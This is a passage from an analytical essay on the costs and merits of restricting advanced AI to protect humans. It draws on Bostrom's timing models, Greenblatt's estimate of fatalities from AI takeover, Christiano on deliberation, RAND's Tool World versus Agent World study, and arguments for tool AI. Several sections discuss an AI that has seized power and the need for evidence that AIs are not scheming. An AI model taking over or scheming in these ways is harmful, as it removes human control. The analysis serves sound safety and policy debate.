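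People need little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would still spend that energy on people only if it preferred doing so to every other use of it. An AI that worked as ARC intends would have that preference.

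In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how keeping people alive would affect an AI that has already taken power and is expanding its industry. It would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might use a trillionth. The restriction rules out uploading them, which would use less, but the difference is too small to matter.

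Greenblatt's estimate assumes an AI with no serious rivals left, whereas ARC relies on the assumption that protecting people takes few resources while AIs are still competing. Greenblatt allows for an exception if several AIs are in an industrial race and can't coordinate, in which case protecting people might take a substantial share of any one AI's resources. His main estimate is therefore much better evidence about the long run than about the years when ARC's assumption matters most.

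Waiting also seems to lose little in the long run. In the comments on his *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano guesses that each year of delay in settling space loses about a billionth of the future's value, because the travel takes millennia anyway. At that rate, a thousand-year delay would lose about a millionth.

He also guesses that bad deliberation will lose far more of the potential value: 10% through easy mistakes, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through hard ones. On these figures, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it reduces the loss from bad deliberation by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

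Waiting could lose far more value than Christiano guessed if it risks a catastrophe that an earlier decision would have prevented. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 each year and the catastrophe destroyed everything, the expected loss would be 100,000 times his guess. His guess also concerns the value of the whole future, so the deaths of people during a ten-year wait hardly affect it.

Christiano had imagined biological humans deliberating for a decade or even a generation, but he concedes that this "might just not be realistic". His tentative best guess is that quick agreements will keep slow deliberators from losing too much ground, and that people will then make up their minds over years or decades.

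### Why the people who decide should change slowly

A check that covers only the next day can miss slow damage. ARC gives the example of a ten-second advert, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads someone to devote herself to paperclips five years later, though nothing looks wrong the day after she sees it. ARC suggests comparing all the futures that looked equally good to her beforehand. In almost all of them she sees some other advert and never comes to care about paperclips, so the AI should distrust the future in which she does.

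This remedy can go wrong if her surroundings change. For example, if most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad and only the normal one kept them sane, she would go mad in most possible futures, and the AI might treat her mad conclusions as her considered ones.

ARC's answer is to presume that people reason best in the conditions they are adapted to, so the AI wouldn't need to know why a new atmosphere was harmful. It could keep people away from some changes, or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly.

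In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai worries that even aligned AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up. This supports slow change, but Dai doubts that slowness is enough. In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he suggests that good habits of reasoning may have spread largely because societies with bad ones were outcompeted. If AI shields everyone from competition, those habits could decay. He thinks bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's value. Christiano, whose estimate is lower, sees little evidence that such backsliding would be permanent. Both estimates are guesses, but even Christiano's is far larger than the loss from a few years' delay.

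Errors could also build up along the chain. If each daily handover had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chain would have about a 69% chance of lasting a year and less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of lasting thirty. ARC points out that people without AI run the same kind of risk, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. People often notice and correct their mistakes, but they can't if they have told an AI to make their current beliefs permanent. This is what worries Christiano most about the easy mistakes, so he would restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

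Slow change can delay a better life. Christiano grants that the best life "may well involve incomprehensible mind-alteration", or virtual reality far better than anything we have now. He wants people to put this off because they still have to decide what the future should be like.

But he doesn't seem to expect everyone to wait. He imagines some of our descendants immersed in highly optimised experiences while a slower community keeps living recognisable lives and guides the future. If one such community is enough, the restriction could exempt volunteers, as long as people who have changed don't take over from those who haven't. This would recover much of what is lost under the human-lives version and let everyone else become familiar with uploads before deciding about them.

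### Who could lift the restriction?

In ARC's scheme, each person decides how far her successors may change. ARC says the scheme could also serve a firm, a neighbourhood or any other group, but it doesn't say how groups should settle their disagreements. An adult could reasonably decide for herself whether to be uploaded, but not whether to fill the galaxy with uploads, because that would use up resources other people might want for something else.

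Christiano's reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* offers a principle but no procedure. He wants people to decide when and how AI becomes part of moral deliberation, rather than have to accept it to avoid falling behind. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* he expects people to move into a simulation only when "everyone is good and ready for it". If this were a formal rule, any reluctant person could veto the move.

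The 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* offers a more definite model, though it concerns a different ban. Its signatories want no one to develop superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

Scientists might agree on whether an uploaded copy retains the patient's memories. If Parfit is right, whether the patient survives would still be left to public support. A ban with no exceptions could keep that support from ever forming, because nobody would have met an upload.

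Waiting can also change who has the power to decide. Christiano imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed. At the start, neither knows who will end up more powerful, so both would gladly agree to treat each other with respect. By the time they finish talking, one of them may be vastly more powerful and have little reason to agree to anything. So they need to agree on a way to decide early, even if they make the decision itself later.

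Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand these decisions over to AIs entirely. The blogger thinks AIs could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and that people probably won't find the right answers to the hardest moral questions and might ignore them if they did. Before the handover, people should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, and have stable preferences but will still change their minds for good reasons. The AIs should also be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over, and should first have handled smaller ones well, such as running a company.

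ARC's design lets anyone in the chain delegate to a machine. The disagreement is about what to do if people never choose to. Bentham's Bulldog warns that measures to prevent a handover in the short term make it less likely to ever happen. That is a reasonable worry about any temporary restriction. But if people have to be convinced that the AIs meet these conditions, they will need to stay in charge until they are.

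The issue became a public dispute in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on a debate about whether people should willingly step aside for AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, responded by rejecting the surrender of human free will and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". That would rule out a company lifting the restriction on its own authority, but democracies might still disagree about uploading or space.

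### What if people never become able to decide?

ARC acknowledges that later people may be unable to work out what to do. They will have many generations to grow and change, and can build whatever tools they like, including other kinds of AI. If they still fail, ARC sees no real hope of solving the problem any other way.

The restriction weakens this argument because it rules out some of the tools later people could use to answer the open questions. Enhanced or uploaded people might think better than anyone can now, but an AI under the restriction couldn't create them. Waiting longer won't help if the questions turn out to be too hard for unaided human minds.

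AI advisers might be enough. *For A Deep Reflection*, also by Bentham's Bulldog, suggests that a few years of reflection with their help might achieve more than a thousand years without it. A reader replies that long chains of moral reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience, and prefers to reflect while expanding into space. Small, reversible trials would answer part of this objection, but people can't easily call back probes that have left the solar system.

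If people stay undecided, a temporary restriction becomes permanent without anyone choosing that. The AI goes on protecting them and gathering resources that nobody uses. A deadline would prevent this, but it would also force people to choose even if they might have good reasons for doubt.

A deadline makes more sense for some questions than for others. If whether a person survives uploading is an empty question, waiting won't settle it, and people could let each adult choose whether to be uploaded. Whether digital minds can suffer may well have an answer that people don't yet know, and a mistake could affect far more minds than there are people alive, so a wait with no fixed end is much easier to justify.

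## The cost in lives of delay and of a permanent ban

Around 170,000 people die every day. If the restriction delays a life-saving treatment for a year, some people the treatment would have saved will die in that year, even if the restriction is later lifted. Delaying the settlement of space for a year harms nobody alive today, but it may reduce the number of people who ever live. Which delay matters more depends on whether we count only people who already exist or everyone who might exist.

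### What people alive today could gain

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist and asks when launching superintelligence would be best for them. It might cure their diseases or kill them all. He compares the choice to heart surgery for a patient who could die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation.

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, but they would live another 1,400 years or so on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

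(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The general form uses death rates. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and no change in quality of life, the threshold is 97.1%. It rises to 98.6% if life also becomes twice as good. If the new medicine adds only 20 years, so that people live another 60 on average, the threshold drops to 33.3%. So the case for accepting a huge risk depends mostly on rejuvenation.

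### How long is it worth waiting?

People could also launch later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r, so after t years it is p₀ · e^(−rt). Each year of waiting reduces the risk, but in the model 2.5% of people die during that year. His formula for the best launch date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

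(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Under the formula, launch should then wait until the risk falls to 18.6%, which takes about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 1%, it is already below that level and there is no reason to wait.

Very fast safety progress favours a short wait because the danger is soon gone. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, since people keep dying while the risk hardly falls. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, it is about 31 years. The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years, a misprint that a reader found by rebuilding the model and reported in the discussion below the paper.

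These results change a lot with the assumptions. In the simple model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best. If people also value each year 3% less than the one before, waiting 29 years is best. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

In more detailed versions, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows again after about a year. The best plan is then usually to build the system quickly and pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing the work into secret or military projects.

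### How much of this gain the restriction would keep

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years depends on medicine that restores joints, arteries and brains to a youthful condition. He mentions uploading only as a further possibility that could make lives vastly longer.

The human-lives version of the restriction allows most of this, though one of his examples is closer to what it forbids. He imagines curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing lost neurons. If a patient had lost most of her memories, it might be unclear whether the person who recovered was still her. But most people would never need treatment that drastic. The results version has the same effect on people alive today.

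Under a strict reading of the means version, people could lose nearly all the benefits and get only the modest improvements that human scientists can follow. If successful trials are enough to satisfy it, people would still get rejuvenation, but some years later.

The table applies Bostrom's simple model to these cases. It assumes that restricted AI has no chance of killing everyone, which favors the restriction. The 20 extra years and the ten-year delay are only illustrations.

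| What people get | Average years left | Better than unrestricted AI if that AI's risk of killing everyone is above |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 40 | 97% |
| Strict means version: 20 extra years | 60 | 96% |
| Looser means version: rejuvenation ten years late | about 1,100 | 21% |
| Human-lives version: rejuvenation on time | 1,400 | 0% |

By this measure, a strict ban on methods nobody understands is almost as bad as never having superintelligence. If rejuvenation arrives on time, the human-lives version loses nothing, so even a small gain in safety would justify it.

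The ten-year delay is probably less harmful than the table implies. A death rate of 1 in 40 for everyone would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but about 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year. Most people are young and will die later than in the model. At the real rate, around 8% of people would die during a ten-year delay, compared with 22% in the model. Most of them would be old or ill, and Bostrom points out that such people have the most to gain from an early launch.

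Once people have rejuvenation, far fewer would die while waiting for a decision about uploading. At a death rate of 1 in 1,400 a year, about 7% of people would die during a hundred-year wait, compared with 92% at the model's present rate. A temporary restriction therefore does least harm if it lets ordinary medicine through first.

Bostrom's timing results show the same effect. In one scenario where the risk starts at 95%, the best pause is 6.3 years at the current death rate. If the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause is nearly 25 years, or 41 years for people who discount the future less. He writes that if people could somehow become safe, individually and collectively, the interests of existing people would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace" of AI development.

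If an upload is still the same person, a permanent ban on uploading would deprive existing people of any life beyond 1,400 years that uploading would give them. If uploads lived for 14,000 years and every year counted equally, people would lose 90% of the possible life-years. But if people discount later years by 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth about as much to them now as 32.6 undiscounted years, and living forever is worth 33.3. Uploading would then add only about 2% in value, unless life as an upload was also much better.

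### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the fraction of people who die. One commenter argues that this shows what is wrong with the model. Suppose we could give 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97%. Almost everyone would find this horrible, but in the simple model it is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets the extra years. If we care even slightly about future generations, it is better, because the survivors could have children.

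Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later versions allow that people may value extra years less when they already have many. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

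The commenter answered that the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 32%. The objection seems right, and it weakens any use of the model as a guide to policy. It weakens the comparison between versions of the restriction much less, because someone who rejects the gamble altogether can still agree that curing people sooner is better than later.

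The commenter also tested what happens if people are willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and would still expect about 1,000 more years of life. Every launch date in the basic table moved back by at least four years. Because this small sacrifice changes the timing so much, Bostrom's case for hurrying depends heavily on leaving future people out.

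DaystarEld, another commenter, objects that Bostrom hardly considers life extension without superintelligence. Bostrom works out what would happen if death rates fell for other reasons, but never estimates how likely this is. If better drugs or specialised AI tools can slow ageing within a few decades, many people alive today could survive a delay. Bostrom agrees that the best delay would then be longer, but notes that progress against ageing has been slow so far. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

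He also thinks existing methods of preserving the dead have a fair chance of working, although hardly anyone uses them. The restriction could delay the revival of preserved people, since reviving them might require uploading their brains.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires were the only people who got it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. The model also leaves out futures worse than death, so a world in which powerful people use AI to enslave everyone else would count as a success as long as the slaves lived a long time. The restriction could be useful in such a case, because the answer to "is this person alive and well?" would clearly be no.

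In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for reckless speed while leaving himself able to deny it by saying that he was only working out what follows from one ethical view. Häggström also objects that the model is based on how much people would benefit rather than on what they want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand years of life. He would require at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

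Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion. He claims only that the interests of existing people are one part of a sensible view and deserve study. He thinks an analysis of the stakes can inform whoever makes the decision, just as a patient can use a surgeon's figures and still refuse the operation. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand for consent.

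One critic in the discussion said that some people want to live in a world they understand. If so, the restriction would have some benefit for them. Bostrom replied that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now, and that most people already live among machines and institutions they don't understand. That is true of phones, but not understanding a phone doesn't leave a person unsure whether her husband is still alive, as a world changed beyond human concepts could.

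### Why longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes

Bostrom weighs lives against lives, while the economist Charles Jones also considers income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises. Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction each year. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

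For example, suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times a year's income. The planner wants to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by how well off the survivors are.

- If every doubling of income is equally valuable, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times richer, at a one in three risk of extinction.
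- If every doubling is worth half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%.

Many people would find the second assumption at least as plausible, since someone who already has a comfortable house gains much less from a second one, while extra years of healthy life don't lose their value so quickly. So the planner in Jones's model should accept a much larger total risk if AI also reduces mortality.

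Tom Houlden later extended the model to include safety progress during a pause and growth that doesn't come from AI. Both should make waiting more attractive, because people get richer and safer in the meantime.

Income lost to the restriction is therefore a weak reason on its own for people alive today to prefer riskier AI, but lost medicine is a much stronger one. A restriction that slowed growth somewhat but allowed rejuvenation would still provide most of the benefits that make riskier AI tempting.

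### Counting everyone who might live

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), unlike in his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts everyone who could ever live. Most of the energy from stars is going unused when it could support people with good lives. Every moment we delay settling space therefore means that fewer people will ever live.

To estimate how many lives delay would lose, he considers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion biological people, 10²³ people would be alive at once. If each lived for a century, about 3 × 10¹³ lives would be lost for every second of delay. Summaries of the paper give this as either over 10 trillion or 100 trillion, depending on how they round.

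The figure for minds running on computers is far higher. Bostrom uses an estimate that computers built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he assumes a human brain needs 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second of delay, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

All these inputs are rough. The computing estimate assumes advanced molecular manufacturing, and nobody knows how much computing a human mind needs. But by Bostrom's numbers, there could be 10¹⁵ times as many digital people as biological ones. Even if his digital figure is a million times too high, there could still be a billion times as many.

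Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put safety before speed, because they should care most about whether settlement ever happens. Galaxies last for billions of years. If settlement would last a billion years, starting a year late would lose a billionth of it (Christiano guesses the same fraction), while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.

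Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of launching AGI against the risk of another catastrophe while waiting. Waiting makes sense until another year would improve the odds of a safe launch by less than that year's risk of another catastrophe. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept. People who care only about their own survival should accept more risk, which fits the difference between Bostrom's two papers.

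### A late start compared with a permanent ban

A billion years of digital settlement at Bostrom's density would contain about 10⁴⁵ lives. The table below shows how much different restrictions would reduce that total, ignoring the possibility that a rival settles space first.

| What happens | Lives lost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement starts 10 years late | 10³⁷ | one part in 100 million |
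| Settlement starts 1,000 years late | 10³⁹ | one part in a million |
| A temporary ban on digital minds has a 1% chance of becoming permanent | about 10⁴³ | 1% |
| A permanent ban on digital minds, with biological settlers instead | nearly 10⁴⁵ | all but one part in 10¹⁵ |

A ten-year delay loses an enormous number of lives, but they are a negligible share of the lives that are still possible. A permanent ban on digital minds loses almost as many lives as extinction does, even if biological people settle every star in the supercluster.

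The results version of the ban would reduce the number of future lives the most. The human-lives version allows digital settlers, so it could be permanent without reducing that number much. The means version might reduce it greatly if no one understands the methods needed to make the settlers' computers.

The risk that a temporary ban becomes permanent matters far more than its planned length. On this count, a 1% chance of it is as bad as ten million years of delay. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes two ways this could happen. When the planned date arrives, people may feel reluctant to go ahead and put it off, then do the same at the next date. Or the decision may always belong to people young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but worries about a single dominant power or an international body with broad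 discretion over timing. A body that enforced the ban worldwide would be the kind he worries about.

### Which ethical views reject the count?

The count of 10⁴⁵ lives matters only if a larger number of good lives makes the future better. Total utilitarians think it does, because they add up everyone's well-being. On the person-affecting view that Bostrom adopts in 2026, nobody is worse off for never having existed, and that includes digital settlers. For average utilitarians, digital minds would improve the future only if they raised average well-being.

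Other people accept adding up lives but doubt the assumptions behind the total. If computers can't be conscious, there are no digital lives to lose, and a future with biological settlers is the best available. If digital minds would often suffer, creating 10³⁸ of them could be a disaster. In either case, a permanent ban could be right.

The count also gives no special weight to human beings. If AI systems wiped us out, then settled the galaxies and enjoyed their lives, a total utilitarian should regard much of the value as saved. That would weaken Bostrom's argument for putting safety first, at least where the danger comes from AI. To avoid this, he would need a reason to expect those systems to have worse lives than our descendants, or no conscious experience at all.

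Taken literally, the count also implies that a permanent results version is worse than any alternative with more than about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of successful digital settlement, even if failure would kill everyone alive. Few people would accept that. The 97% gamble is the reverse case, in which counting only existing people made it reasonable to risk the whole future to lengthen their lives.

Most people probably hold neither view. One critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests asking any politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. The critic is confident they would call it a catastrophe, though no one alive would die early. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

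People who are unsure which view is right can give some weight to each, as Bostrom suggests with his "moral parliament", in which different ethical theories have seats. Members representing existing people would press for rejuvenation and care little about when space settlement begins. Total utilitarians would accept centuries of delay, but not an irreversible ban on digital minds. The two groups could agree on the human-lives version, with ordinary medicine allowed from the start and the question of digital settlers left open.

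## The economic output lost when AI stays under human direction

Restricting AI could also make people poorer. Lost income may be a weaker reason to accept danger than lost medicine, but companies and governments would probably notice it first, and economists can at least try to estimate it.

The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can replace workers and researchers, and firms can run as many copies of it as their computers allow. On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large by 2045.

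Sytsma chose the two worlds as extremes and expects reality to fall somewhere between them. Agent World is the less familiar of the two because economists have mostly studied AI as a tool, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out.

### How the two economies grow

In Tool World, output depends on capital, technology and human workers:

Y = K^α · (A · H)^(1 − α)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. Sytsma sets α, the share of income that goes to capital, at 0.35. In Agent World, N AI agents join the workforce, and each does the work of ω people:

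Y = K^α · (A · (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

Sytsma lets ω range from 1 to 10. If agents doubled the effective workforce while capital and technology stayed the same, output would rise by 57%. In Tool World the workforce grows only as fast as the population, at 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware there is. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on this hardware every year, and its price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Each unit of hardware can run χ agents. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, χ rises as hardware gets cheaper, which roughly represents agents building and improving other agents.

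Technology improves through research. As Sytsma describes it, the relationship is:

growth rate of A = λ · R / A^φ

R is the total research effort, and λ makes productivity growth start at its recent rate of about 0.9% a year. With φ at 0.45, ideas get harder to find as knowledge builds up. If A quadrupled, it would take nearly twice as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate. (The equation in the report puts φ in a different place, where raising it would make ideas easier to find, so the version here follows his explanation instead.)

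In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, AI agents do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people, although one passage gives the upper limit as 10. Sytsma also lets φ move by up to 0.03 in either direction as agents take over research, since they might get in each other's way or might organise better than people do.

### What 1,000 simulations found

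Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Both worlds start with the same economy in 2025.

| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. It usually starts to pull ahead after 10 to 15 years. By 2045 its output averages 3.55 times Tool World's. Sytsma rounds this to 3.6, but the figure appears elsewhere in the report as "three times" and "nearly four times".

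A few extreme runs raise this average a lot. In some of them, Agent World's economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. If each economy grew at its median rate for 20 years, Agent World's would be about 1.7 times as large, which is still a big difference but much smaller than the average.

Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by 0.1 percentage points a year on average. Agents in these runs are inefficient and short of computing power. The research equation for Agent World also leaves out the boost that human researchers get from AI tools, so research can be slower there if the agents contribute very little.

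The gains depend heavily on agents' share of the research workforce. Growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World when that share is below a quarter, but the gap exceeds 25 percentage points a year by 2045 when it is at least 90%. If this is right, a compromise that let agents do half the research would capture only a small part of the benefit.

The most important assumption, and one of the least certain, is χ, the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run. Sytsma measures hardware in petaFLOP-days, where one unit is the work a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations per second does in a day. He assumes that a full-time agent needs between 100 and 100,000 units. But he also cites an estimate that the human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would let one unit run about four full-time agents. If agents are that efficient, the model has far too few of them and the real gap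 could be much larger. On the other hand, the model has no explicit limit on electricity, and billions of agents would need a great deal of it.

### How much would safety have to be worth?

Sytsma then asks how valuable the benefits of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. He imagines a planner who values output c according to a standard formula:

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or log c if γ = 1

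A higher γ means the planner dislikes risk more, although one sentence in the report mistakenly reverses this. For each world, Sytsma calculates the guaranteed output that the planner would value as much as the uncertain simulated output. He then calculates how much Tool World's output would have to increase for the planner to value the two worlds equally.

With γ at 0.5, the increase is 23%, which is worth about 2.8 times a year's output in 2025. With γ at 10, it is 10%, or about 1.2 times a year's output, which for the United States is roughly $32 trillion.

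These amounts are small for an economy that could have been 3.6 times as large. One reason is that most of Agent World's lead comes late, and Sytsma discounts the future by 8% a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for about 21 cents. A cautious planner also gives little weight to the few runs with explosive growth. If the lead lasted beyond 2045, the benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's output.

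The same formula shows how much risk would cancel out the gain. With γ at 0.5, the planner would prefer Tool World if Agent World had more than about a 10% chance of immediately ending all economic output. With γ at 1 or above, the planner would prefer Tool World if there were any such chance, because the formula treats zero output as infinitely bad. Jones's model of growth and extinction risk depends on the planner's preferences in a similar way.

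For a temporary restriction, the output lost per year of delay matters more. Sytsma estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's output, with a range from 20% to 380%. He concludes that a safety measure is not worthwhile if it delays agents by more than about two years, because the loss would then exceed the 1.2 years of output that a very cautious planner would give up to stay in Tool World.

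This can't be quite right, since a two-year delay shouldn't lose as much as having no agents at all until 2045. Sytsma is comparing a median that ignores risk with a figure for someone strongly averse to risk. In his one-year estimate, he also moves the whole economy forward, including growth that would have happened anyway. An economy growing at Tool World's 2% would gain about 20% of a year's output from that shift, so perhaps a third of the 60% has nothing to do with agents.

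### What the gap leaves out

Sytsma assumes that developers have made agents that are safe and do what people want, that job losses cause no lasting disruption, and that an agent can replace a worker in any job. Studies of current AI suggest that it often works better alongside people. If that continued, a shortage of people would slow Agent World too.

Adoption could also take longer than the model allows. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), Sytsma compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took time to change the economy.

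Tool World is slow largely because of how Sytsma defines it. Its AI can never add to the workforce, and its researchers never become more than 1.9 times as productive, even after 20 years of better tools. He based these productivity gains on estimates that AI tools had raised productivity by 14% to 60% in various jobs. But in the research equation, only total research effort matters, so a tool that made every researcher ten times as productive would speed up discovery as much as adding agents that did nine times the work of the existing researchers.

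The bigger problem with using the two worlds to measure the restriction's cost is that they differ in how independently AI works, while the restriction limits AI's methods or results. A company run entirely by AI would belong to Agent World, but the human-lives version of the restriction would let it grow wheat, build houses and write tax software, because none of that makes it unclear who is alive. A surgeon who used AI tools to upload a patient's mind would belong to Tool World, but both limits on results would forbid the operation.

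The human-lives version might therefore lose very little output by 2045, since uploading and the most extreme brain medicine will probably still be a small part of the economy. The results version would lose little more if it allowed AI workers. But if it banned any machine that might or might not be conscious, it could rule out the AI agents that account for nearly all of the gap.

Tool World is most like the strict means version. If people had to understand every method before an AI could use it, growth would depend on how fast they could learn. A looser version that allowed methods after successful trials would lose much less output.

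### The case for tools

Some people think society could get most of the benefits of AI without building agents that can replace people. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" by not building them. He worries about AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence, and would allow many systems that have only one or two of these properties.

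Under his proposal, governments would limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which AI runs to 10²⁰ operations per second. Anyone who built or operated a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it did, even if they were not at fault. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong enough safety guarantees. The most powerful systems would need a licence, and developers would have to provide those guarantees before building one.

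Aguirre doesn't think physics needs a million digital geniuses, because existing physicists could do far more with better tools. He would also let people combine several limited systems into one powerful system whose workings they could follow. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that cures would be of little use if AI caused a war or the collapse of society.

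If some benefits turn out to need more powerful AI, Aguirre would wait until people can build it safely, and he expects almost everyone to still be alive to enjoy them. That expectation is reasonable for a short wait, but about 8% of people would die over ten years.

The limits on computation would also need regular tightening. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general AI, a system that needed 10²⁷ operations when he published his essay in March 2025 would need only about a fifth as many by December 2026.

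Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, also wants tools instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any task better than people. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports a talk in which he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Web Summit's *The 95% AI* summarises his later talk about tools with one or two of Aguirre's three properties. His examples include self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

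In Sytsma's model, tools add only about 5% as much growth as agents do. Part of Sytsma's disagreement with Tegmark is about what counts as a tool. Sytsma would treat a self-driving taxi as an AI worker because it replaces a driver. Tegmark calls it a tool because it can do only one kind of job. An economy full of such narrow machines could grow much faster than Tool World and still satisfy Tegmark.

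The psychologist Geoffrey Miller compares general AI to stem cells, which can turn into any tissue but are also especially likely to become cancerous. The body keeps only a few stem cells and relies on specialised cells for nearly all its work. Miller expects that narrow AI could deliver almost every specific benefit people hope to get from AGI, including longer lives.

The comparison also weakens Aguirre's argument, because every specialised cell descends from a stem cell. He notes that AI companies already make many of their smaller, specialised models by training them on the outputs of larger general ones, so banning the general models could make the specialised ones worse.

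### The case for agents

The idea of tool AI goes back at least to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would also drive the car. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent AI could work as a tool in this way, and would be far safer if it did.

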